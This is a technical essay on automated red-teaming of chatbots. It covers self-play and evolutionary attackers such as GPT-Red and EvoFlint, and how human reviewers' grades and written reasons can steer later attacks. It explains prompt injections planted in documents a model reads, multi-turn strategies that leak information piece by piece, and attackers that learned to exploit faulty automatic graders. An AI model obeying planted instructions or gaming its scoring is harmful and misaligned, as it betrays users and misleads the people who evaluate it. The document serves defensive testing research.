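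Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the attacker's work between two levels. The upper level chooses the aim of the next message, such as turning the conversation to the costumes, and the lower level writes the words. The upper level then has to learn from perhaps ten decisions in a conversation, whereas a single-level attacker has to learn from every word it chooses. This resembles EvoFlint's phases, except that the aims come from training rather than a written plan.

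### Self-play in GPT-Red

GPT-Red, an internal OpenAI model, had the largest published training run of any attacker, but it mainly looks for prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions to make a model disobey its developer or user. For example, someone might hide a line in an online review telling the studio's chatbot to reveal the ending, then wait for a user to ask for a summary of the review. Success usually depends much more on one well-made piece of text than on a long persuasive dialogue.

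In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker for prompt injection and pointed out that no single grader could cover all the goals an attacker might have. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a later attacker that the company trained against its web-browsing agent. This attacker could test a draft in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning before trying again. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle rare and delayed rewards.

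Those attackers trained against a target that OpenAI updated separately, whereas in self-play the attacker and the defenders train together. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), each round begins with an ordinary task for a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attack. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering text that a real attacker could not reach. The defender then carries out the task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the outcome.

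| Type of attack | What earns the attacker a reward | What earns the defender a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A valid attack that achieves its goal | Resisting the attack and completing the original task |
| Persuading the model to give a harmful answer | An answer close to the most harmful one possible | A refusal or a safe answer, as appropriate |

The defender has to complete its task because it could otherwise learn to be safe by doing nothing. In the example, a chatbot that refused to summarise any review would never reveal the ending, but it would be useless.

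Although the second row includes some multi-turn conversations, Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on attempts to obtain harmful answers. GPT-Red's results therefore show what self-play can do with enough computing power, but they are weak evidence about the conversations that EvoFlint searches for.

Here too, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks in early runs with one defender. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so the attacker had to find each one's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. A varied set of opponents thus helps keep the attacks varied, as the archive does in EvoFlint.

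Training also taught the attackers to exploit faulty scoring. In one exercise, the defender was forbidden to use symbols, and an attacker asked it to answer in Chinese. The automatic check counted the Chinese characters as symbols, so the attacker received a reward even though the defender had followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous cases.

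### How GPT-Red's attacks hardened GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished GPT-Red before using it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the models that trained alongside it. Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of these attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept back whole sets of tasks, including all those that involved writing software.

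GPT-5.6's results vary greatly with the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the paper, the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a message to the model rather than in a document it reads. Wallace and colleagues report that it failed on 4.1% of a difficult type that imitates the model's own reasoning, compared with 94.8% for the older GPT-5.1. On the held-out attacks and tasks involving planted text, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. OpenAI also reports that the model kept its normal abilities, so it did not become safer simply by refusing more.

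Most of these tests used GPT-Red's own attacks, so they show mainly that GPT-5.6 resists the attacker that trained it. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 contest, counting one grade that Wallace and colleagues corrected. That test is more independent, but it is also easier because the contestants targeted earlier models and could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

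A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues gives better evidence of GPT-Red's effect than the comparison with GPT-5.1, in which the two models differ in many other ways. They trained similar defenders against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

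### Written lessons and trained weights compared

Writing lessons takes far less computing power than training the attacker. RedEvoAgent's skill for MiniMax-M2.5 took about 1,000 attack runs: 560 to measure the tools, 240 to collect experience and 200 to validate revisions. EvoFlint's search takes about 1,350 conversations per target. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models. A smaller attacker would take much less, but would still require access to the attacker's weights and many more conversations than writing a page of notes.

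Training may help an attacker on hard targets even when it can already keep notes. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and the untrained GPT-5.5 the same ten tasks and let both carry lessons from one attempt to the next. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The trial was small, with three runs for each attacker.

Text is also easier to read, so a studio's safety team can check a lesson about the hospital set against the transcripts and write a new rule for the chatbot. With a trained attacker, the team can read the attacks but has to infer what the model has learnt. But a readable lesson may still be false, and EvoFlint's scoring might not reveal the error.

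The evidence on transfer is mixed. Zhang and colleagues moved the skill for MiniMax-M2.5 unchanged from Claude Code to Codex. The attack success rate was 90.5%, compared with 80.8% for no skill and 92.8% for a skill evolved in Codex. The transferred skill also helped two other attacker models. But the target was always MiniMax-M2.5, so the experiment didn't test whether the lessons work on other targets. They may well not, because a lesson such as "this chatbot refuses questions about the final scene" describes one target.

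GPT-Red trained against many defenders, which encouraged a more general skill at probing whatever model it faces. It found working attacks in unfamiliar settings, including an office vending machine run by an AI agent, and in one set of scenarios it succeeded more often than human testers had. This ability to generalize is the strongest argument for training if a tester expects to examine many models.

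Human corrections are much easier to add to text than to a model's weights. Suppose EvoFlint's memory contains the lesson that asking the chatbot to speculate works well, and a reviewer notices that the chatbot was inventing endings. The reviewer can delete the lesson or write a better one, and the next generation will use the change. With a trained attacker, the same correction would require changing the reward and retraining, or adding enough corrected examples to outweigh the old ones. People can also guide a trained attacker through its instructions, and Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red followed examples and general advice well. But instructions don't remove the mistaken habit from the weights.

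A reviewer's lessons should be tested the same way as a machine's. RedEvoAgent's check on separate cases would work for both, since it compares only the results. It could also show whether the reviewer's reasons add anything missing from the attacker's own record.

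## What human reviewers record and where it enters the attacker

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a comparison of instructions for human and automated red teamers, found that people usually judge the result after the attack, while automated attackers receive scores during the search and adjust to them. Flint combines the two approaches by having people judge finished conversations and using their judgements to write later ones.

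### The Flint annotation process

According to Meena, Centific's reviewers carry out three checks on each conversation:

1. They grade it from 1 (clearly safe) to 4 (severe violation) and justify the grade in writing.
2. They check whether any step broke the target's safety policies and give their reasons.
3. They check the automated evaluation, flag any discrepancy and explain it.

A second reviewer then checks that the annotation is accurate and complete. Flint distils the annotated conversations into lessons for each policy and uses them to guide later attacks. The reviewers covered eight policy categories, including self-harm, refund abuse and tampering with product reviews.

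Meena calls the reviewers experts but does not say how many there were, what training they had or how often they agreed. She also defines only the two ends of the scale, so it is unclear whether a 2 or a 3 is the lowest grade that counts as a violation.

The three checks cover only harm, so a chatbot that refused every question would look perfect on Flint's grades alone. NIST, the US standards agency, also has annotators assess whether a dialogue met the user's requirements, how it ended and how useful the answers were.

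Suppose the attacker asks the film studio's chatbot about the last week of shooting over eight turns. At turn 3 the chatbot mentions a hospital set. At turn 5 it says that the costume department made mourning clothes for the mother and sister, and at turn 7 it says that the actor playing the brother was not needed for the final scene. The judge grades each reply separately, finds that none of them reveals the film's ending, and labels the conversation safe.

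A reviewer grades the same conversation 3. In this example, 2 means a hint, 3 means a reader could work out the main event, and 4 means the chatbot gave away the whole ending. The reviewer writes that the three details together show that the brother dies, marks turn 7 as the step that completes the leak, and records that the judge was wrong because it read each reply alone.

### Six ways to use human judgements

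A developer could use this record, and other kinds of human judgement, at six points in an evolutionary attacker.

| What people supply | What it can change | Use in Flint, according to Meena |
|---|---|---|
| Starting strategies | The first generation of plans | Not mentioned |
| Grades | The fitness of a strategy | Reviewers give grades, but she does not say that selection uses them |
| Written reasons | The lessons that guide later attacks | Yes |
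| Corrections to verdicts | The judge's rubric, examples or threshold | Reviewers record corrections, and she says that annotations sharpen the evaluation, but not how |
| Preferences between conversations | A reward model that scores new conversations | Not mentioned |
| Judgements of similarity | The distance measure in the archive | Not mentioned |

Only the use of written reasons has been described all the way from the reviewer to the next attack. The other uses are possible designs, but the last two would fit Flint, which Das Sarma describes as having both reinforcement learning and a quality-diversity archive.

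### Starting strategies from experts

Experts can contribute before the search begins. Qiao and colleagues write that EvoFlint can start from hand-written strategies, including those by domain experts, although their own runs used only model-written strategies. For example, a film editor might know that continuity notes often give away who survives, which a language model could take several generations to find.

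In an interview in *Psychiatric Times* (2026), Monperrus and Stenqvist propose testing chatbots with simulated patients who follow structured scripts based on real clinical presentations, such as psychosis or an eating disorder. The tester would measure whether the chatbot escalates or dampens the patient's distress. To use such scripts in EvoFlint, someone would have to rewrite them as phases.

Expert strategies may still reflect guesswork about users. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, found that few of them drew on user research to decide which harms to look for. Interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom the testing was meant to protect.

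A person can also supply just a persona instead of a full strategy. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), the tester chooses either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user, such as a yoga instructor, and a model rewrites test prompts from that persona's point of view. This takes the tester little time, but most of the knowledge about the persona then comes from the model.

Selection can quickly remove an expert's contribution. If the film editor's strategy fails in its first three conversations, it may never become a parent. A developer who pays for expert strategies could protect them for a generation or two, though some conversations would then be used on strategies that do not work.

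### Grades as fitness

Using a person's grades as fitness is an old idea. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys about 250 papers on systems in which a person scores the candidates and the computer breeds new ones. It traces the field to Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like drawings by picking the ones he wanted to keep. Later systems evolved music, car designs and hearing-aid settings, which are easier to judge than to define with a formula.

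In the film example, suppose the strategy's other two conversations produced only refusals. On the judge's grades alone, its ASR and peak severity are both 0, so the attacker would probably discard it. If the developer counts a human grade of 3 or above as a violation and rescales the grades to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, the strategy has an ASR of 0.33 and a peak severity of 0.67. It would then rank above a strategy with an ASR of 0 and a peak severity of 0.5, which had produced one partial leak and no violation.

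The correction also changes what fitness measures. EvoFlint's peak severity comes from a single reply, and no single reply here warrants 0.67. The reviewer graded the whole conversation, so the new score includes harm that builds up over several replies.

The main obstacle is fatigue. Takagi reports that people can usually keep up for only 10 or 20 generations. In one art program he describes, the user chooses from 20 images per generation, or 200 over 10 generations, and each image takes seconds to judge. EvoFlint produces about 270 conversations per generation. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 45 hours.

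Conversations are also tiring to review. A user can compare pictures side by side but has to remember one melody while listening to the next, which Takagi identifies as a separate cause of fatigue. The jazz program GenJam reduced this burden by letting the listener rate each phrase as it played. A reviewer could likewise grade a conversation turn by turn, but might then miss, as the judge does, what the replies reveal together.

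Takagi's survey supports a short scale such as Flint's. People found scales of five or seven levels less tiring than 100-level scales, because people can't reliably tell a 62 from a 63. The coarser ratings slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, far more than the five that EvoFlint runs. Simulations also suggested that evolutionary search tolerates normal fluctuations in a person's ratings.

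A developer with a limited budget would probably use human grades for some conversations and the judge's grades for the rest. This can distort selection. If people review only conversations that the judge called safe, their corrections can only raise a strategy's score, which favors strategies whose conversations happened to be reviewed. Reviewing only flagged conversations has the opposite effect.

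### Written reasons as lessons

Flint reflects on each conversation after it ends, much as EvoFlint's automatic memory does after each generation. The reviewers' reasons add information about which approaches made progress, how the target's safeguards responded and where the target narrowly avoided a violation. Meena writes that the lessons moved the attacks from academic and hypothetical framings towards realistic people asking for help. Most of the named strategies in EvoFlint's GPT-4o archive present the request as professional or academic work, so reviewers' reasons might broaden the range of attacks an automated search finds, though the two systems differ in other ways.

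In the film example, an automatic reflection based on the judge's verdict might produce the false lesson that questions about the shoot do not work on this chatbot, which would steer later conversations away from a real weakness. With the reviewer's explanation, the lesson becomes that the chatbot releases production details one at a time without considering what they reveal together. The attacker could also apply this to questions about the soundtrack or costumes.

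A reviewer's explanation can also be wrong, because the reviewer infers it from a single conversation. The chatbot might have mentioned the mourning clothes regardless of what the attacker had asked before. The model that distils the reasons may also drop a qualification, such as that the approach worked only on films already in cinemas.

Some failures should not become lessons. *SkillEvo* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for improving the written guidance of customer-support agents. The system sorts failed conversations into gaps in the guidance, limits of the agent or its tools, and errors in the evaluation. Only the gaps lead to new guidance, and the system first merges cases that point to the same gap.

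The same sorting would help an attacker. If a conversation failed because the attacker never tried asking several departments, that is worth recording as a lesson. If the attacker model refused to write the next message, a lesson about the target would be misleading. If the judge missed a leak, as it did here, the judge also needs correcting.

Yan and colleagues also warn that repeated revision makes guidance longer and contradictory, and replaces specific facts with vague statements. Their system therefore compares each revision with both the previous version and the original. In Flint's case, "ask about departments separately" could become "be indirect" after a few rounds, and the attacker would learn little from that.

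### Corrections to the judge

Human corrections can also change how the judge scores every later conversation. Takagi describes a related method in a program that schedules nurses. The program searches for a schedule without the head nurse grading each one. When she finds a schedule unacceptable, she adds the missing constraint to the scoring rule and restarts the search.

The studio's original rubric might have included the question "Does this reply reveal how the film ends?" A corrected version could be "Taken together with the earlier replies, does this reply let a reader work out how the film ends?" The new wording will only have an effect if the judge also receives the earlier replies. The developer could instead add the reviewed conversation to the judge's instructions as an example, lower the threshold for a violation or retrain the judge.

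A single correction to the rubric can easily make the judge flag too much. It might flag any conversation that mentions a hospital, including one about a comedy set in an emergency ward. The developer should therefore test the new rubric on other conversations that people have labelled, including many safe ones, and count both the leaks it catches and the false alarms it adds. The archived strategies also need new scores, as after any change of judge.

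That test should use different labels from the ones that shaped the rubric. Reinforce Labs also uses human labels purely for measurement. To compare EvoFlint with a rival attacker, people labelled 20 conversations per policy for each method. The comparison would be less convincing if the developer had already used those labels to adjust the judge or the attacker.

Reviewers may also defer to the judge. Someone who sees "safe" before reading the film conversation may skim it and agree. Meena does not say whether Centific's reviewers give their own grade before they see the automated one. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has submitted a grade is safer.

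Publishing how well the judge's grades match independent human grades could also make automated testing more credible. The red teamers in *Organization Matters* made limited use of automated tools and widely distrusted them. One argued that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking.

### Preferences and reward models

Some judgements are easier as comparisons. A reviewer who cannot decide between a 2 and a 3 may still be sure which of two conversations came closer to revealing the ending. A reward model learns from many such choices to give each conversation a score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person ranks conversation A above conversation B is

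P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the model's scores. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The model can then score thousands of conversations that nobody has read, for use either as fitness or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

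Interactive evolution used a simpler form of this idea to reduce user fatigue. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation through Fuzzy Systems* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) used a program to predict the user's scores while evolving designs for a tiny mechanical resonator. In a robot experiment that Takagi describes, a person shone a light at the robot whenever it behaved badly. The system learned a model of the person's preferences, and evolution then continued without them.

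Takagi's survey also reports disappointing results. One interface sorted candidates by predicted score. The predictions worked well in simulation, but a test with people found no significant reduction in fatigue. In another system, a neural network meant to filter out unmusical melodies also performed poorly.

In red teaming, the search could exploit a reward model just as it can exploit a judge. If the model learned mainly from conversations about shooting locations, it may score any talk of hospitals highly. The developer would need new human comparisons as the conversations change. Flint's reviewers grade each conversation individually. Two conversations with different grades, such as a 4 and a 2, could serve as a comparison, but two with the same grade could not.

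### Similarity judgements and the archive

People could also supply a better measure of diversity than EvoFlint's distances between descriptions. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator sees three solutions and says which of the last two is more similar to the first. The system learns from these answers to place similar solutions close together on a map, and an evolutionary search then tries to fill the map.

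Suppose the reference strategy asks about costumes for the last day. The second asks about the hospital corridor, and the third compares the film with others. A reviewer says that the first two are more alike, because both piece the ending together from practical details. The system learns from the loss

L = max(0, m + D₁₂ − D₁₃)

where D₁₂ and D₁₃ are the distances from the reference to the second and third strategies, and m is the margin by which the similar pair should be closer. If the description distances are 0.8 and 0.6 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.3, so training changes the map. Once the distances are 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is 0. The costume and hospital strategies would then compete for a place in the archive instead of looking like separate discoveries.

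Ding and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robotic arm that had to reach as many positions as possible. The scores below cover all the solutions found during the search.

| How the search measured diversity | QD-Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the data, without feedback (best version) | 53.0 | 63.2% |
| Feedback collected once, before the search | 54.5 | 62.7% |
| Feedback refreshed during the search | 72.5 | 77.3% |
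| The arm's true position | 74.8 | 79.5% |

Feedback collected before the search hardly helped, because it was about random early solutions that looked little like the later ones. With fresh feedback, the search came close to one that knew the true measure, but its final archive scored lower, at 56.4 against 74.8. In a second task, with a robot in a maze, refreshing the feedback raised the score for all solutions from 35.6 to 42.0, but the final archive scored slightly lower than with feedback collected once.

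No person gave feedback during these searches. For the robots, a program computed the answers from the true positions. In a third task, which produced varied images, the answers came from a model trained on earlier human judgements. People evaluated the finished images, and judged the new method's images more diverse in 66.7% of responses and the standard method's more diverse in 24.8%.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a similar method and also reports that the learned measure fits human requirements better than patterns in the data alone. This evidence is encouraging, but neither paper tests the general idea on conversations.

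Reading would take most of the reviewers' time, since each judgement involves three conversations. Reviewers could judge conversations they had just graded, which would add little time. Ding and colleagues also found that the search improved as the learned map became better at predicting judgements it had not been trained on. A developer could therefore set some judgements aside and stop collecting more once the map predicted them well enough.

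### Measuring disagreement between reviewers

All six uses assume that another competent reviewer would say roughly the same thing. To test this, two people must grade the same conversations independently. The table shows invented grades for 100 conversations.

| First reviewer | Second: 1 | Second: 2 | Second: 3 | Second: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
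| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The reviewers gave the same grade 67 times. Some of that agreement is luck, since both gave many 1s, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.50. But ordinary kappa treats a 1 against a 4 as no worse than a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

O_ij is the share of conversations that the first reviewer graded *i* and the second graded *j*. E_ij is the share expected by chance if each reviewer assigned grades at random but used each grade as often as they actually did. The penalty w_ij is |*i* − *j*| with linear weights and (*i* − *j*)² with quadratic weights.

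For these grades, the average linear penalty is 0.36, against 1.03 by chance, so linearly weighted kappa is 1 − 0.36/1.03, or 0.65. With quadratic weights, it is 0.78. A company could therefore report agreement of 0.50, 0.65 or 0.78 for the same reviews, so readers need to know which version it used.

Reviewers can have a good weighted kappa and still disagree where it matters most, on whether a conversation is a violation. If violations start at 3, scores of 2 and 3 receive the same penalty as scores of 1 and 2, although only the first disagreement affects the ASR. In the table, at least one reviewer saw a violation in 34 conversations, but both saw one in only 20 of those.

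As Meena describes the process, Flint's second reviewer checks an existing annotation, so they see the first grade and may accept a 3 where they would have given a 2. This check should catch missing reasons and obvious mistakes. To measure agreement, Centific would also need second reviewers to grade some conversations without seeing the first annotation.

Appen, another data-labelling company, recommends mixing in test questions with known answers to keep reviewers calibrated. It also lists several agreement measures besides kappa, including Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two reviewers and missing grades.

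Disagreement among reviewers can mean the rule is faulty. If half of them think that naming the hospital is a leak and half do not, the studio has not decided what its chatbot may say. Averaging the grades to 2.5 would hide the problem and give the attacker an unclear signal to learn from. The studio should settle the rule and have people regrade the affected conversations.

### Choosing conversations under a fixed budget

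EvoFlint's full search produces about 1,350 conversations per target, or 225 hours of reading at ten minutes each. If the studio can pay for 25 hours, it has to choose which 150 conversations reviewers will read.

Takagi describes one solution from interactive evolution, in which a program predicts the user's scores for 200 candidates and displays only the best ten. This suits someone who wants one attractive design. In red teaming, it would send reviewers the conversations that the judge already rates highly, so they would find false alarms but never see a leak that the judge had missed. Choosing conversations with borderline scores would also miss leaks like the one in the film conversation, which the judge was confident was safe.

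Some reviews should therefore come from conversations that the judge labels safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 such conversations contain a real leak. A random sample of 50 would include one leak on average. Reviewers may find more by sampling conversations without a refusal, because a target usually has to keep responding to leak information gradually. If 200 of the 1,000 conversations have no refusal and contain 16 of the 20 leaks, a random 50 from that group would include about four.

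Other good candidates are conversations on which two judges disagree and conversations from strategies that the search is about to use as parents. A wrong score for a parent also affects its offspring.

If reviewers sample flagged conversations more heavily than others, the tester has to weight each group by its size when calculating the success rate. Suppose the judge flags 350 of the 1,350 conversations and marks the other 1,000 safe. Reviewers read a random 100 of the flagged conversations and confirm 70 violations, then read a random 50 of those marked safe and find one more. They have found 71 violations in 150 conversations, or 47%. This overestimates the rate for the whole search, because two-thirds of the conversations they read were flagged, compared with about a quarter of all conversations. The weighted estimate is (350 × 0.70 + 1,000 × 0.02)/1,350, or about 20%.

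### Delay between label and use

One of Reinforce Labs' hosted EvoFlint runs takes a few hours, while 150 reviews would take one person more than three working days. Unless the search pauses for review, the reviewer's comments on the first generation will arrive after the last generation has finished. Meena does not say when in the process Flint receives its annotations.

Takagi notes that people rate candidates relative to others in the same generation, so an early rating may mean something different from a later one. A vague hint about the hospital might earn a 3 when every other conversation ends in refusal, but only a 2 after the reviewer has read several full leaks. Written definitions and a few fixed examples for each grade would limit this drift. Ding and colleagues found a related problem in their work with a robotic arm, where feedback on early solutions was a poor guide to later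 ones.

People do not have to intervene in every generation. In the Japanese version of *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2002), Takagi describes a program that evolved rules for classifying flaws in stainless steel. The search ran automatically except for a person's evaluation every 100 generations, when the rules changed substantially. EvoFlint's five-generation search is too short for such a schedule, but reviewers could work between searches and use what they learn from one to guide the next.

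The studio could update its chatbot while reviewers are still reading, and a lesson about the old version might no longer hold. *Organization Matters* found that red teaming often takes place just before release, when it is difficult to use the findings in the product's design.

### Cost and strain

Longer conversations give reviewers much more to read. Centific's *PRISM evaluation suite* (2026) lists a Flint benchmark of 1,406 conversations averaging 13.73 turns each, or about 19,300 turns in total. Having a second reviewer read every conversation would double the amount of reading.

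Meena does not report what the annotations cost. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which trains models to follow the right instructions when several conflict, allows a rough comparison with the cost of human attackers. Its developers hired 127 remote workers in the United States, and each attacked ten combinations of a system and a task. Most combinations had 17 workers and a bounty of $510, or $30 per worker. At that rate, the bounties for all 1,270 assignments would total about $38,000. Reviewing a finished conversation should take less effort than inventing attacks, but reviewers have to repeat the work whenever the search produces new material.

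Reading harmful text also strains reviewers, regardless of how many ratings they give. Flint's categories include child safety and self-harm, and Meena describes no support for reviewers. For *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 practitioners tried an interactive red-teaming tool. The researchers warned them about distressing content and told them they could pause or stop at any time. This is a reasonable minimum for a short study, but people who read such conversations every day would also need limits on their hours and the option of switching to milder categories, such as coupon abuse.

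Shorter extracts would spare reviewers some of the worst material but weaken the review. In the film example, someone who saw only turn 7 would read that an actor was not needed for a scene and would have no reason to object. A compromise is to show the whole conversation, blur the passages that an automatic filter flags as most disturbing, and let the reviewer decide whether to reveal them.

Reviewers must also be free to skip a conversation. But if they skip the most disturbing ones, the human record will contain too few severe violations, and the target will look safer than it is. The tester should record each skip separately, offer the conversation to a reviewer who is willing to read it, and not count it as safe in the meantime.

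## How much human feedback has helped

The most direct evidence on human feedback comes from Flint. Meena compares a baseline attacker with a human-informed version, whose learning loop included Centific's annotations. Both versions attacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same goals. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of conversations in which the target broke the policy.

| Policy category | ASR, baseline | ASR, human-informed | Change in points |
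|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 18% | 55% | +37 |
| Gift cards and payment | 67% | 100% | +33 |
| Refund abuse | 55% | 73% | +18 |
| Self-harm | 64% | 73% | +9 |
| Review tampering | 91% | 100% | +9 |
| Coupon and price abuse | 75% | 82% | +7 |
| Illegal activity | 89% | 73% | −16 |

The unweighted mean rises from about 66% to 79%. Meena describes a better result than her table shows. She writes that child safety and self-harm improved most, but self-harm gained only 9 points, well behind gift cards and refund abuse. She also writes that the fraud categories consistently reached full coverage, which is true of gift cards and review tampering but not of refund abuse or coupon abuse.

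She does not discuss the drop in illegal activity. Centific's reviewers also annotated conversations about counterfeit goods, but the table has no row for that category. If it had fallen as much as illegal activity did, the mean gain would be 10 points instead of 14.

### The probable sample size

Meena gives no sample sizes, but the percentages suggest that each category probably had about 11 conversations. Eleven of the fourteen percentages are what 11 conversations would produce, such as 18% (2/11), 55% (6/11) and 73% (8/11). Samples of 22 could produce the same figures, but about half of their results would fall between elevenths, as 5/22 (23%) does. The chance that all nine matching figures below 100% were elevenths would then be about 1 in 500.

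Centific's separate Flint benchmark offers weak support. Its 1,406 conversations cover 11 models, four attack methods and four policy categories, which is about eight conversations per combination if they are spread evenly. The benchmark's page gives inconsistent figures for some of these counts.

With 11 conversations, one success changes the rate by 9 percentage points, so the gains for self-harm and review tampering are one extra success each. The largest gain was for child safety, which went from two successes to six. If those eight successes had fallen at random among the 22 conversations, a split at least this unlikely would occur almost one time in five (two-sided Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.18). If gift cards went from 6 of 9 to 11 of 11, the same test gives *p* = 0.07, which is not surprising for the lowest *p*-value among seven categories.

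The categories together provide stronger evidence than any one of them alone. With the inferred sample sizes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from 1 to 27 points. A test that compares the two versions within each category and combines the results gives *p* = 0.04, or 0.07 with a standard correction for small samples. A sign test, which doesn't use sample sizes, gives *p* = 0.125 for six increases out of seven. The human-informed version probably succeeded more often on these goals, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

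Even these calculations overstate the evidence in Flint's favor, because they treat every conversation as independent. All the human-informed conversations drew on the same annotations, so one lesson that happened to work could have improved several results at once.

The three percentages that do not fit 11 conversations are all in the baseline column. They fit 6 of 9 for gift cards, 6 of 8 for coupon abuse and 8 of 9 for illegal activity, although the first two would also fit 12 conversations. Reinforce Labs may have run 11 conversations in every category and failed to get a usable score from seven baseline conversations. In that case, both versions would have had eight successes on illegal activity, and the 16-point drop would come entirely from the two unscored conversations. The mean gain could then be anywhere from 12 to 21 points, depending on how the seven unscored conversations would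 have ended.

Reinforce Labs reports using 20 human-labelled conversations per policy for each method in its comparison of EvoFlint with GOAT. On self-harm, EvoFlint succeeded in 55% of conversations and GOAT in 25%. This 30-point gap is inconclusive (Fisher's test, *p* = 0.11), even though the sample is almost twice the probable size of Flint's.

### Other explanations for the increase

Even if the increase is real, its cause is uncertain. Meena attributes it to better attacks, and her observation that the conversations became more realistic supports this. But she does not report how often the attacker used each style or how often each style succeeded, and at least three other things could have raised the ASR.

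The same annotations may have changed the judge. Meena writes that they sharpen Flint's evaluation but does not say whether a model or people decided which test conversations were violations. Suppose a judge that reads each reply separately finds two leaks in 11 conversations held by the film studio's attacker. After human corrections, the judge reads the replies together and finds six leaks in the same conversations. The ASR rises from 18% to 55%, even though the attacker has not changed. Scoring both versions of the attacker with the same fixed judge would rule this out.

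The human-informed version may also have learned from more conversations than the baseline, in which case some of its gain may come from the extra conversations and not from the people who read them. Meena calls the baseline an automated agent but does not say whether it learned from as many conversations. An attacker can improve considerably from its own record. Automatic lessons raised RedEvoAgent's ASR by about 16 points, slightly more than Flint's mean gain.

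Finally, the lessons may have contained information about the test. Both versions pursued the same goals, but Meena does not say whether the reviewers had already annotated conversations about those goals. In the film example, a reviewer's note might explain that the brother dies. An attacker that has read the note could ask the chatbot to confirm this, which would work only for that film. Less obviously, a lesson might describe a quirk of Gemini 2.5 Flash and be useless against any other model.

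### Other tests of human guidance

Almost any change to an attacker's instructions can alter its success rate, even if the new text contains no insight into the target. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* shows this with an experiment of 22,500 attacks. The researchers took five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises and had a model rewrite them into 45 versions, covering three types of harm at three levels of detail. They gave every version to the same attacker model and tested its attacks on five open-weight targets.

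Instructions with examples had higher success rates, while those with explicit definitions of harm had lower ones. Short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Since the examples and definitions came with the five original templates, some other feature of those templates could explain part of the difference. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model served as attacker and target.

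These results matter for Flint because a reviewer's written reasons make the attacker's instructions longer and may add examples. Some of the benefit could come from the format of those examples, regardless of how well the reviewer understood the target. But a reviewer who carefully defines each violation could make the attacker worse.

Human guidance does not always help. General advice written by people barely changed RedEvoAgent's attack success rate, though that advice was not based on the target's replies.

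Companies also use human attacks as starting material. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI sometimes gives its automated attacker an attack that people invented and has it look for all the variations. This is sensible because a person may supply an idea that the machine can keep refining. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red responds well to examples, but they base this on reading its attacks and give no success rates with and without examples.

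### An experiment that could isolate the effect

A better experiment would compare four versions of the same attacker, each with the same underlying model and number of learning conversations. The ASRs below are invented.

| Version | Lessons the attacker receives | ASR on new films |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | None | 40% |
| Automatic lessons | A model's reflections on past conversations | 52% |
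| Shuffled annotations | Lessons from human annotations attached to the wrong conversations | 50% |
| Human lessons | Lessons from human annotations attached to the right conversations | 60% |

The human lessons gain 20 points over no lessons, but only 8 over automatic lessons. The 8-point gain is the relevant one for a studio deciding whether to pay for annotation.

The shuffled version tests whether the content of the annotations matters. The experimenter attaches the grade and written reasons for one conversation to another conversation from the same policy category. The resulting lessons have about the same length, tone and vocabulary as the real ones, but don't describe what happened in the conversation. If they work as well as the real lessons, the benefit comes from the extra text or the general topics it mentions.

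Shuffling can also produce misleading lessons, such as advice to avoid the hospital set when that approach had worked. The shuffled version would then do worse than one with harmless filler, and comparing it with the human version would overstate the reviewers' contribution. This is another reason to treat automatic lessons as the main comparison.

The test must use films that don't appear in the annotated conversations. It should also include a second chatbot that played no part in the attackers' learning. If the lessons from human feedback help only against the original chatbot, they may still be worth paying for, but the studio would have to pay for them again for the next chatbot.

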